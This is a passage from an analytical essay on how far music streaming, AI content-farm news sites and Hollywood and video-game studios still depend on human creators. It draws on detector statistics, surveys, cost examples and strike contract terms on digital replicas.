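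Deezer has licensed its AI-music detector to other companies since January 2026, and *Billboard* uses it to check its charts. Large numbers of AI uploads and a high rate of fraud both help Deezer sell the detector. Low listening to AI music helps too, because Deezer presents it as proof that its policies work.

Some of Deezer's figures are hard to reconcile. It found 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million by the end of August 2026. The difference averages about 118,000 tracks a day, well above the highest daily rate Deezer has reported. Perhaps newer versions of the detector also found older tracks. A single Deezer announcement in April gave the fraudulent share of AI streams as 85 per cent in one place and up to 70 per cent in another.

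Even so, errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between uploads and listening. If the true AI share of listening were double the published figure, it would still be at most 6 per cent. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also reports no sustained rise in listening to match the uploads. Deezer's figures are much less reliable as evidence of small changes, such as the rise from 0.5 per cent to between 1 and 3, because a better detector alone could produce that rise.

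### What Deezer did with the supply

Deezer has received tens of millions of AI tracks that it did not commission. Unlike an oil state, which spends its windfall, it has mostly tried to keep these tracks away from its listeners. It excludes tracks it detects as AI-generated from algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists. In June 2025 it began labelling albums that contain at least one such track. In July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud, as well as those that nobody plays. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026) reported that a filter due in December would let listeners remove fully AI-generated songs from their search results.

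These policies make the low listening figure hard to interpret, because listeners might dislike AI music or might never come across it. Deezer attributes the figure to the exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations.

Deezer could partly separate the two explanations by looking only at streams that begin with a search. If listeners rarely search for AI songs by name, even ones that are well known elsewhere, the low figure probably reflects their tastes. This test would be less useful for background music, which people rarely search for by title.

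### What listeners know and want

In November 2026 Deezer published its second annual survey by the polling company Ipsos, of 9,000 people in eight countries. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80 per cent wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among the 6,672 who used streaming services, 72 per cent wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated music, and 41 per cent wanted to be able to filter it out.

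The survey also found that 74 per cent of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer compared this with its own data on more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October, nearly 57 per cent of whom already had at least one such track. The two figures cover different people. If they covered the same people, at least 31 per cent would have been mistaken, but people who transfer their music to a new service may have unusually large collections, which are more likely to include at least one AI track.

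False alarms could also inflate the 57 per cent. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 human-made track in 10,000, about 10 per cent of people with 1,000 human-made tracks would appear to have an AI track, as would about 39 per cent of people with 5,000. But the false alarm rate can't be as high as the 5.6 per cent in Liu and colleagues' test, because almost everyone with 100 tracks would then have had at least one flagged, and 43 per cent of the new subscribers had none.

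In the 2025 survey, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97 per cent could not tell which were which. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, someone guessing at random would pass one time in eight, so a pass rate of 3 per cent is worse than guessing. Perhaps the human song sounded artificial, or many people answered that they didn't know. Three songs are also too few to show that listeners can't recognise AI music in general.

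The surveys suggest that many listeners care whether a human made a song, even though they often cannot tell by listening. Labels therefore affect how much leverage creators have. A platform that replaced human songs with unlabeled machine-made ones could lose only the subscribers who disliked the sound, but labeling them could also drive away those who object to machine-made music.

### Whose wishes Deezer is following

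Deezer's policies match what most listeners say they want, which fits the view that audiences keep culture responsive, but the timing only partly supports that view. Deezer was already excluding and labelling AI tracks before Ipsos carried out the first survey in October 2025, so the results cannot have prompted those steps. Deezer added the filter later and justified it by citing the 45 per cent of streaming users who had asked for one.

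Deezer had other reasons to act. It needs licences from record companies, which don't want AI tracks to dilute their royalties. It also wants to stop fraud, and its strict policy advertises the detector. Playing AI tracks that strangers upload wouldn't save it much. Streaming services typically set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it largely according to streams, so a genuine stream of an AI song moves money from musicians to whoever uploaded the song, and the service keeps no more than before.

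Comparing countries where opinions differ would better test whether a platform responds to its listeners. Wendel reports that 61 per cent of Brazilians thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent across all eight countries, and that Americans had become much more negative within a year. Deezer announced the same measures for everyone. If it later relaxed them in Brazil and tightened them in the United States, that would be good evidence that it was responding to its listeners rather than to the record companies, whose interests are much the same in both countries.

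Nearly all listening on Deezer is still to music that people at least helped to make, so Deezer isn't yet an example of an institution that stayed responsive after it stopped needing human creators.

### Payments and Spotify's commissioned music

Payment data can reveal a loss of creators' leverage that doesn't show up in upload or listening data. The journalist Liz Pelly, in her book *Mood Machine* (2025) and an extract in *Harper's Magazine*, described a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content, in which production companies supplied background music on terms that gave Spotify a better margin than ordinary licensed music. By 2023, according to Pelly, more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz", consisted almost entirely of such tracks. Some of the musicians who made them took an upfront fee and gave up ownership of the recordings. Spotify denied encouraging its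 staff to add the tracks to playlists.

Suppose a service earns 100 and pays 70 for music. It then moves a fifth of its streams to commissioned tracks that cost half the usual rate. It now pays 56 for the remaining music and 7 for the commissioned tracks, so its total bill falls to 63. People still made every track, so the human share of works, listening and payments stays at 100 per cent. The loss appears only in payments to human creators as a share of the service's revenue, which falls from 70 to 63 per cent.

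This ratio would be a better third measure than the human share of payments, but it reflects how musicians bargain as well as how much the platform needs them. A platform may pay musicians little because it can do without them or because they bargain separately. Much of the money goes to record companies, so the ratio could also hold steady while musicians' own incomes fell.

Pelly's account suggests that a service could most easily replace musicians on playlists like "Deep Focus", which people put on while they work and may not know or care who is playing. If Spotify generated these tracks itself at almost no cost instead of commissioning them, it would save nearly all of the remaining 7 in the example. It could not save this much with AI songs that other people upload and own.

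So far Spotify has restricted AI music from outsiders. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) reports that Spotify decided in August to label the profiles of fully AI-generated artists and stop recommending their songs. By October it had labelled thousands of profiles and removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). For songs made partly with AI, Spotify relies on voluntary disclosure by artists in the credits.

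Spotify's figures include spam of every kind, so they cannot replace Deezer's as a measure of AI music. The figure of 75 million removals dates from September 2025, when Spotify first announced it and Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported it.

Under rules YouTube clarified in July 2025, creators cannot earn advertising money from mass-produced or repetitive videos, but they can use AI in original ones. They must also disclose realistic scenes that AI has made or altered. A count of the videos YouTube penalises would therefore mainly show how many videos are repetitive, and would reveal little about how many were made by people.

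### The revenue a platform would lose

Of the five measures, only the share of revenue that a platform would lose without its creators directly tests whether the platform is creator-independent. This share is the *d* in *dR* + *k*, the limit given earlier on what creators can demand.

Opinion surveys give only a rough idea of *d*. The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reports that 40 per cent of respondents to the 2025 Deezer survey said they would skip AI songs entirely. Michigan Public reports that about a third of people in a survey by the data company Luminate were indifferent to AI music. But listeners who skip AI songs may still keep their subscriptions, and people often don't do what they tell pollsters they would.

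A platform could measure its dependence on human creators with an experiment like Google's, which hid news from some users. Deezer, which had 9.7 million subscribers in late 2025, could put 1 per cent of them, or 97,000 people, in each of three groups. It could replace half the recommended songs with unlabelled AI songs for the first group and labelled AI songs for the second, and leave the third group's recommendations unchanged. If 2 per cent of subscribers normally cancel each month, groups of this size would usually be large enough to detect a rise to 2.2 per cent. The difference in cancellations between the first two groups would show how much of the audience's preference for human work depends on labels. Most listeners want to know when a song is made by AI, so withholding labels would raise an ethical problem, and Deezer might first have to ask for volunteers who agreed not to be told.

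Even a good experiment would probably understate how much losing every creator would hurt a platform. Subscribers who get some AI recommendations can still search for their favourite singer, and listeners would probably miss the last tenth of human music to go far more than the first. An experiment lasting a few months is also too short to show whether people would get used to the change.

The answer also depends on who leaves. Most professional musicians can't remove their recordings from a service because a record company controls the recordings. When Universal Music took its catalogue off TikTok for about three months in 2024, its artists lost the exposure whether or not they agreed. An experiment that removed a label's whole catalogue would measure the label's leverage, which its musicians share only if they can do so under their contracts.

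### Licences for training

A platform that no longer needed new songs from people might still need a generator trained on human music. Universal, Sony and Warner sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The settlements included licences for new services planned for 2026. Udio stopped its users from downloading the songs they made, which keeps those songs off services such as Deezer.

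These licences show that the AI companies still needed something from the record companies, though they may have needed permission more than music. A company facing a large copyright claim will pay to end it even if its generator already works. Copyright law gave the record companies leverage, much as it did for European publishers in their dealings with Google.

AI companies can also buy human music from sources other than the major labels. Liu and colleagues note that Meta trained three of its music generators on its own collections and on music licensed from the stock libraries Shutterstock and Pond5. A company that can train on stock music needs the major labels less, though the songs it generates may be less appealing.

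The share of the price paid for new recordings is what matters to working musicians. Suppose an AI company pays a label 10 a year and would still pay 9 if the label never released another song. Then 9 is rent from the archive, and 1 reflects the need for people making music now. The company could learn the true split by training one generator on recordings up to 2020 and another on recordings up to the present, then comparing how many listeners prefer each. The gap might be small for lullabies and large for dance music, where styles change quickly.

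This measure also differs from the other four because it shows how much the AI company, rather than the platform, needs musicians. A platform that buys finished songs from that company may never deal with a musician.

### Which measure to track, and who holds the data

The best measure to track is the revenue a platform would lose without human creators, because it measures dependence directly. Platforms could estimate it by experiment every year or two, separately for background music and for songs that people choose by name, since an average could hide that AI had completely replaced human creators in one category. Between experiments, the best substitutes are genuine listening to human-made music, split by whether it began with a search or a recommendation, and payments to human creators as a share of revenue. The human share of uploads is the least useful measure, though it is the easiest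 to publish.

| Measure | Who holds the data | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of new works | Platforms and the distributors that deliver songs to them | Deezer's announcements |
| Human share of listening | Platforms | Charts and public playlists |
| Payments to human creators | Platforms, record companies and collecting societies | Mostly totals, without a split between human and AI work |
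| Revenue lost if creators left | Platforms, if they run the experiment | Almost nothing |
| Need for human work in training | AI companies and record companies | That a licence exists, but seldom its price |

Outsiders could already calculate a version of the figure that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. *Billboard*, which uses Deezer's detector, could publish the AI-generated share of the widely consumed songs on its charts. *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms* (Dent, 2026) describes a tool that checks playlists from rival services. Researchers could use it to sample Spotify's background playlists every month. Without Spotify's help, they could detect AI tracks beginning to fill "Deep Focus", provided the detector recognised the generator. They still could not see how many subscribers had left as a result, or how much Spotify had saved.

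## News sites without reporters

Thousands of websites, known as AI content farms, publish generated news articles with almost no reporters. The articles usually carry invented bylines, and most of the sites get their income from advertising. These sites come closest to testing the rentier analogy, although few of them ever employed reporters.

### How a content farm makes money

In early 2024 the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began receiving alerts from news sites he had never heard of, and found that their journalists did not exist. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the sites' articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews or AI paraphrases of real journalists' work. A content farm can automate the whole process by using software to collect stories from other outlets, rewriting them with a language model, and publishing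 them with generated pictures.

Most readers reach these sites through search results, social media or Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. Manach found that Discover had recommended invented stories, including one that France would abolish banknotes in October 2025 (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*). Many of the operators specialise in search rankings, and some also make money from links that raise other sites in search results.

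The rest of the income comes from automated advertising exchanges. When someone opens a page, software auctions its advertising space in a fraction of a second, and advertisers bid largely on what they know about the reader. One campaign can run on thousands of sites, so advertisers rarely know where their advertisements appear. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, describes a farm called News 24, which claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. The claim was false, since Coca-Cola was not a sponsor, but the page carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies.

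The operators of one network accidentally left their instructions to the AI visible in the code of more than 200 sites, which published lifestyle slide shows rather than news. From these, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, worked out that each slide cost 4 cents to generate, so the longest articles, with 56 slides, cost about $2.24. Each slide could carry eight advertising banners. The three work for DoubleVerify, which sells advertisers protection from such sites.

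Revenue is harder to estimate. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that another group of networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and one of them could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If a single network had all those visits and earned $240,000 a year, it would make about one cent per visit.

Suppose, then, that a farm earns one cent per visit and publishes 100 articles at $2.25 each. The numbers of visits here are invented:

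| | Visits | Revenue | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 articles with 20 visits each | 1,980 | $19.80 | $222.75 | −$202.95 |
| 1 article that Discover recommends | 50,000 | $500.00 | $2.25 | $497.75 |
| All 100 articles | 51,980 | $519.80 | $225.00 | $294.80 |

An automated article pays for itself after 225 visits, while a reporter's article that cost $300 would need 30,000. The farm can make a profit even when nearly all its articles lose money, so it has little reason to check any of them. But it starts losing money as soon as Google Discover stops recommending the few that succeed.

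### How many there are

By March 2026, NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms across the 16 languages it tracks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It counts a site if AI produces a substantial portion of the content, the site doesn't clearly say so, and an average reader would assume people wrote it. Software from the detection company Pangram Labs finds candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts remove the false alarms.

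Some of the growth may come from NewsGuard's new software finding old sites, rather than from the farms multiplying faster. In an earlier count, NewsGuard searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*. It now reports 300 to 500 new sites a month, or at least 3,600 a year, which is faster than the total had been growing. NewsGuard also sells its list to advertisers, who have more reason to buy it if the problem is growing.

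Manach's count is much higher. By July 2026 he had found more than 15,000 sites in French alone. He keeps the list secret so that operators won't know he is tracking them, which also makes his count hard for others to check.

The marketing firm Graphite counted articles instead of sites. It ran about 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through three AI detectors. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the AI share of new articles at 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same as a year before. The sample was not limited to news. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) adds that many people use AI to outline, draft or edit their own writing, which makes it harder to class an article as human or AI.

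AI articles make up a much smaller share of search results. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI had generated 14 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google Search and 18 per cent of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. If half of all the articles competing to rank were AI-generated, a human-written article would be about six times as likely to rank as an AI-generated one. The true advantage may be smaller, because search results can include articles from before ChatGPT. These figures also exclude Discover, where many of Manach's farms look for readers.

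Estimates of AI writing across the whole web differ widely. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated 24 per cent for pages in all languages a month later. Both studies used the same free version of Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages and corrected for the detectors' errors.

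In the largest audit of newspapers, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled about 9 per cent as wholly or partly AI-generated. Pangram's chief executive is a co-author. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer version of Pangram labelled as AI 188 of 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. The paper used that sample to compare detectors, so the higher share doesn't show that newspapers' use of AI has doubled.

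All these figures depend on how often detectors are wrong. Graphite checked for false alarms using articles published before ChatGPT, and for misses using articles Graphite generated itself. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a harder test, with 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated.

| Test | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
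| Pangram, in Graphite's test | 1.8 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Copyleaks, in the same test | 1.8 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| GPTZero, in the same test | 1.4 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Pangram, on newspaper opinion pieces from before ChatGPT (Russell and colleagues) | 0.1 per cent | Not tested |
| Pangram, on the seven AI sites (*Synthetic Sources?*) | Not tested | 45 per cent |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 newspaper articles that Pangram flagged would be mistakes. At the 1.8 per cent that Graphite measured, nearly a fifth would be.

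The 45 per cent figure is more worrying, though copying may explain part of it. If a farm copies a reporter's article with few changes, a detector that classifies the text as human-written is correct. Detectors may therefore miss the farms that copy the most from other people's work.

### Whom the farms respond to

Nobody appears to have compared how often farms and newspapers correct their errors or answer complaints. But readers have little chance of getting a correction from a farm. They have no real author to write to, and Waugh reports that operators often move to a new web address when someone exposes them.

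Content farms respond to clicks much better than newspapers do. DoubleVerify found instructions telling the AI to put the most shocking slides first, hint at danger and "inject real emotion" into every paragraph. If readers tired of frightening headlines about moles and rashes, the operator could change the instructions for 200 sites in an afternoon, faster than any newspaper could retrain its reporters. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) notes that the articles often made no sense, which suggests that the operators wanted people to see the advertisements and did not care whether they came back.

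A content farm that rewrites other outlets' stories can't cover a council meeting that no reporter attended. Some farms only pretend to be local. NewsGuard has linked 358 farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites look like local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Such propaganda sites need readers but not advertising income, so they depend more on their sponsor than on what readers will pay for. The same is true of AI-made films commissioned by a government.

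None of this shows that AI made the farms unresponsive, because most of them were farms from the start. Sites that once employed journalists are better evidence. Manach found several in France that had replaced their journalists with AI without telling readers. In *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought publications including *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily* and filled them with AI articles. They found plagiarism, fabrication and invented experts with fraudulent credentials. But the sites were already struggling, and they got a new owner and AI at the same time, so either change could have made them worse.

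### Newspapers that kept their editors

Established newspapers have automated much less, though the amount varies widely. Russell and colleagues found AI text in 1.7 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15 per cent, while Hearst's was below 1 per cent. Advance Publications used AI for 81 per cent of its weather reports, which are routine and easy to check against data. About 43 per cent of the flagged articles across the sample mixed human and AI writing, so in many cases a reporter was still involved.

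Readers of these newspapers can complain to a publisher, but they seldom know when AI was used. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only 7 disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use.

The newspapers' editors also let many errors through. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations and wrong statistics. This suggests that editors can't be relied on to make AI-written news safe, although a few of the newspapers may have had no editors. One, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of articles by AI personas.

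The comparison did not match articles by newspaper or subject. AI articles may come disproportionately from papers with too few staff to check anything. If so, those papers' human-written articles could be worse than average too. The comparison also had no comparable sample from content farms, so it can't show how many errors the newspapers' editors prevented. Researchers could find out by comparing AI coverage of the same events by newspapers and content farms, counting the errors in each version and how many remained a month later.

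### How well the farms fit the theory

The farms look like rentier states in two ways. Their money comes from advertisers who have no interest in how the farms treat readers, and production takes very few people. Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites Manach found, an average of at least 25 sites each.

But an oil state controls its oil field, whereas a farm controls neither its traffic nor its advertising. Google often supplies both, through Discover and its advertising service AdSense. It told Waugh that it keeps the vast majority of low-quality, mass-produced content out of Discover. In the Brown Brothers case, Google seemed to take lasting action only after Harrison Dupré and Christian published their investigation. Brown Brothers stopped publishing the same month, at least temporarily. Oil buyers also know they are getting oil, while many of the farms' advertisers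 would leave if they knew what they were paying for. NewsGuard's list lets advertisers exclude farms before they bid.

A site can sometimes survive losing one source of readers. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin that targeted important US House races. Google's products avoided promoting them, but ChatGPT used them in its answers.

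The farms' profits may not last long enough to count as rent. Manach believes at least two owners have become millionaires. But early operators sold video tutorials on how to exploit Discover, and some now call the French market overcrowded and have moved on to other countries. As with AI-made songs, access to an audience remains scarce, and for these sites Google controls much of it.

A good name that someone else built is the closest thing a content farm has to an oil field. Some operators in the DoubleVerify case used lapsed web addresses, including one tied to a financial blogger who had died. Brown Brothers bought whole publications. An established name can attract readers for a while with almost no further work, but it loses value as they learn what the site has become.

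Most content farms still need reporters, though they don't employ them. A site that paraphrases Politico is creator-independent, but it would have nothing to paraphrase if Politico and its competitors closed. This dependence gives reporters no leverage, because the farm takes their work without asking and they can't go on strike against the farm alone. Farms that invent stories, such as ones about pyramids under mountains, don't need reporters even indirectly.

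### Whether they displace reporters

AI articles could fill the web without taking anything from newspapers, and the distribution of AI text gives this view some support. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites linked to them. They found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group but only 11.6 per cent in the most connected. Much of the least connected group consists of small businesses and personal sites, such as a German hair salon and a Louisville dog-walking service, which would never have hired a reporter.

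Displacement is most likely on Discover, where farms and newspapers compete for the same space. Reach, a large British newspaper publisher, said in late 2024 that Discover had become its biggest source of referrals. Brown Brothers' sites often held the top places in Google News' personalised feed, with many slight variations on one story. Mattis and de Vreese (2025), in *Breaking the News?*, argue that generative AI is changing the media structurally, as well as making disinformation easier to produce. A loss of readers would be one such change only if newspapers then employed fewer reporters.

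Any jobs that newspapers lose could have other causes. OECD's *French Newspapers File Complaint Against Google Over AI-Generated Summaries* (2026) describes a complaint by a federation of nearly 300 newspapers that Google's summaries divert readers and revenue from their sites. Those summaries appear in search results, so comparing visits from Search with visits from Discover would help separate the two causes.

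Researchers could also compare subjects. Suppose a newspaper's visits from Discover fell by 30 per cent for articles about pensions, which the farms cover heavily, and by 10 per cent for court reports, which they rarely cover. The farms might then be responsible for about 20 percentage points of the fall for pensions articles. If the paper then cut its pensions reporters but kept its court reporters, and papers in countries with few farms did not cut their pensions reporters, that would be good evidence that the farms were displacing reporters.

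A quicker test is to check which sites gained the visits that Brown Brothers' sites lost after the halt. If the visits went to newspapers and magazines that cover the same subjects, the company had been taking their readers. If they went to other content farms, removing one farm does little for reporters.

Google could learn more by repeating its European experiment, this time replacing the news it hides in Discover with articles from content farms. If Discover then lost far fewer users than in the first experiment, reporters would have lost leverage over Google, even if no newspaper had yet cut a job.

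## What performers' and writers' strikes show about creators' leverage

Screenwriters and actors, unlike the reporters whose work content farms copy, can strike against the studios that use their work and force them to manage without it for a while. Since 2023 their unions have gone on strike three times, partly over AI, and in 2026 they negotiated two more contracts without striking.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors and other media workers. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which acts for the studios and streaming services. SAG-AFTRA bargains separately with video-game companies.

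| Contract | Strike | Votes in favour | End of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 2 May to 27 September 2023 | 99 per cent | 1 May 2026 |
| Film and television actors, 2023 | 14 July to 9 November 2023 | 78 per cent | 30 June 2026 |
| Video-game performers, 2025 | 26 July 2024 to 11 June 2025 | 95 per cent | 31 October 2028 |
| Writers, 2026 | None | 90 per cent | 1 May 2030 |
| Film and television actors, 2026 | None | 91 per cent | 30 June 2030 |

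The actors were most divided in 2023, when some opponents of the contract thought its AI terms were too weak. They appeared more united in 2026, when 91 per cent of those voting said yes, but only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted, according to Se-kyung in *SAG-AFTRA’s 91% yes ends the labor question*.

### How far the studios moved in 2023

Hyperallergic's *Striking Screenwriters Say No to ChatGPT* reports that the WGA initially demanded a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using it to supply source material for them, and training it on members' work. The studios offered annual meetings about technology instead. In August, 113 days into the strike, they promised that writers would "not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The September contract went further than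 this promise on the first two demands but did not ban training. By then the actors were also on strike, so the writers may not have won these terms alone.

Under the contract, AI-generated text counts as neither a script nor source material (WGA, 2023). Without this rule, a studio could generate a draft, hire a writer to improve it, and call the job a rewrite in order to pay her less and reduce her credit. Under the rule, the AI draft affects neither her pay nor her credit (WGA West, *Know Your Rights*). The studio must also tell her that AI produced the draft, and cannot make her use AI.

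The rule stops a studio from using AI to pay less for a script, but the studio can still save money by hiring fewer writers. If AI makes each writer twice as fast, a series may need only half as many writers. Staffing rules address this more directly. The AMPTP (2023) dismissed the WGA's staffing demands as a "hiring quota", but the studios later agreed to minimum numbers for many series. A studio with such a minimum still depends on writers because its contract requires it to hire them.

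SAG-AFTRA wanted studios to get consent and pay whenever they used AI to replicate an actor, and to stop training AI on actors' work without permission, according to LAist's *WGA Says Studios Are Trying to Get Striking Writers to Cave*. The union won consent and payment requirements for replicas, but no general ban on training.

The strikes were expensive for both sides. They largely shut down American film and television production, and Fortune (2023) reported that Sony had withdrawn the release date of a Spider-Man film. Warner Bros. Discovery estimated that the strikes would reduce its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million. The Milken Institute, a Californian think tank, estimated that the state's economy lost more than $5 billion, including losses to caterers, drivers and others outside the dispute.

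Many writers went almost five months without film or television work. The guild valued its opening demands at $429 million a year, the studios' last offer before the strike at $86 million, and the final contract at $233 million. Over its two years and seven months, the final contract was worth about $380 million more than the studios' pre-strike offer. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Gains* (2023) valued the actors' contract at more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding.

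A strike is an imperfect test of how much studios need creators, because stopping production also saves money. Suppose a streaming service earns 100 a year and spends 40 on new programmes. Six months without production saves it 20, while its revenue might fall by only 5 because subscribers still have finished programmes to watch. The larger losses come later, when it has nothing new to release. Anything else it can release then lets it hold out longer.

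### Filling the schedule without writers

Television networks filled that gap with unscripted shows long before AI. Fox ran short of scripts during the five-month writers' strike of 1988 and picked up *Cops*, which follows real police officers and first aired in March 1989. During the 2007–08 strike, NBC revived *American Gladiators* and CBS showed a winter season of *Big Brother*. In 2023, ABC planned to fill most of its autumn evenings with unscripted shows.

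These programmes did not have to resemble the dramas they replaced, because many viewers just wanted something to watch. The networks therefore lost less of their audience than they would have with an empty schedule. But the writers still had some leverage, and in 2008 they won coverage for work made for the internet.

A substitute introduced during a strike can also outlast it, as *Cops* did by running for more than 30 years. Strikes gave networks a reason to experiment with unscripted television, though they don't explain its whole rise, since *Survivor* became a hit in 2000 without one. A long strike could similarly push studios to try AI sooner, and unlike *Big Brother*, AI could be used to finish a half-made film.

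### Whether a replica can work while its owner strikes

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or appearance that can be used to create performances the performer never gave. Under the 2023 film and television contract, the employer owns any replica it makes during a production. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that the employer must still get the performer's consent before using the replica in another film, and in most cases must pay again. The request must describe the intended use in reasonable detail.

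An actor's consent to a digital replica means less when refusing can mean losing the job. SAG-AFTRA told members that a producer could decline to hire an actor who would not agree to a replica. A star may be able to refuse and still be hired, but an actor with two lines probably can't.

The 2023 contract also left a gap by letting studios continue during a strike with any use of a replica that the actor had agreed to before it began. Suppose a strike would delay a film by 20 weeks, at a cost of $1 million a week. The studio would pay up to $20 million to avoid the delay. If it could break the lead actor's strike by using his replica to finish the film for $3 million, and audiences didn't mind, it would pay no more than that. SAG-AFTRA assured members that the gap would not prevent a strong strike, which was reasonable while replicas could do little.

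Video-game performers had more reason to worry, because a game character may need only a performer's voice. Their talks began in October 2022, and the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals before the strike, according to Anime News Network. In ABC News' *Hollywood's video game actors want to avoid a strike*, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AI the major obstacle to a deal.

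In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) published its AI proposals alongside the employers'. The employers wanted a strike to suspend performers' consent to the use of their digital replicas only for the games the strike covered. Many games already in production were exempt, so an employer could have kept using a performer's replica on an exempt game even if she refused to work on it herself. The union argued that this "massively undermines our lawful right to strike".

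By May the employers had partly given way. In SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), which despite its place on the union's website is the employers' offer, performers could suspend consent for exempt games by written notice. The later contracts went further than the 2023 one:

| Contract | Use of a replica during a strike |
|---|---|
| Film and television, 2023 | Allowed if the performer had already agreed to that use |
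| Video games, 2025 | Performers can suspend consent for new material, except where a game already generates their speech in real time |
| Film and television, 2026 | Forbidden wherever the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |

Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) explains that performers cannot withdraw consent during a strike once a game includes a replica for real-time speech. This exception could become important because a character that chats with players can then produce new lines throughout a strike. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *SAG-AFTRA Reaches ‘Tentative Agreement’ With Video Game Companies Over AI Protections* describes several incidents, including SAG-AFTRA's complaint during the 2025 dispute that *Fortnite* had used AI to voice Darth Vader in place of union work.

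Under the contract, a performer receives at least a session fee for every 300 lines, or about 3,000 words, that her vocal replica speaks. For real-time speech, the minimum is 7.5 times the union's basic rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. The union had asked for five times the basic rate for every year of use. The employers' final offer did not mention yearly payments, so performers would have earned more under the union's proposal if a game stayed online for two years or more.

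The game strike lasted 320 days, more than twice as long as the writers' strike. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the game strike temporarily halted much of the work on games. But games exempt from the strike limited its effect, according to the International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*. Activision also recast characters in a *Call of Duty* game. These performers had less leverage than film actors partly because other people could replace them.

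Some employers accepted the union's AI terms much sooner. ABC News' *Video game performers reach agreement with 80 video games on AI terms* describes interim contracts that let performers return to work on those games during the strike. Some developers could evidently work under these terms, though those who had little use for replicas gave up little by signing. TRT World reports that performers approved the final contract in July 2025.

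### Tilly Norwood and other synthetic performers

Requiring consent protects actors from replicas of themselves, but a studio could also generate a performer who resembles nobody. In September 2025 Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actor and producer, presented an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood at an industry event in Zurich and said that talent agents were interested. Many actors were furious, and SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by a program trained on performers' work without permission or pay. Van der Velden called the character a work of art and denied that it was meant to replace anyone.

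The reaction shows that actors would resist synthetic performers, and it may have deterred agents, who would risk losing human clients by signing one. It is weaker evidence about whether audiences would refuse to buy tickets to a film starring Norwood, because they had not yet faced that choice.

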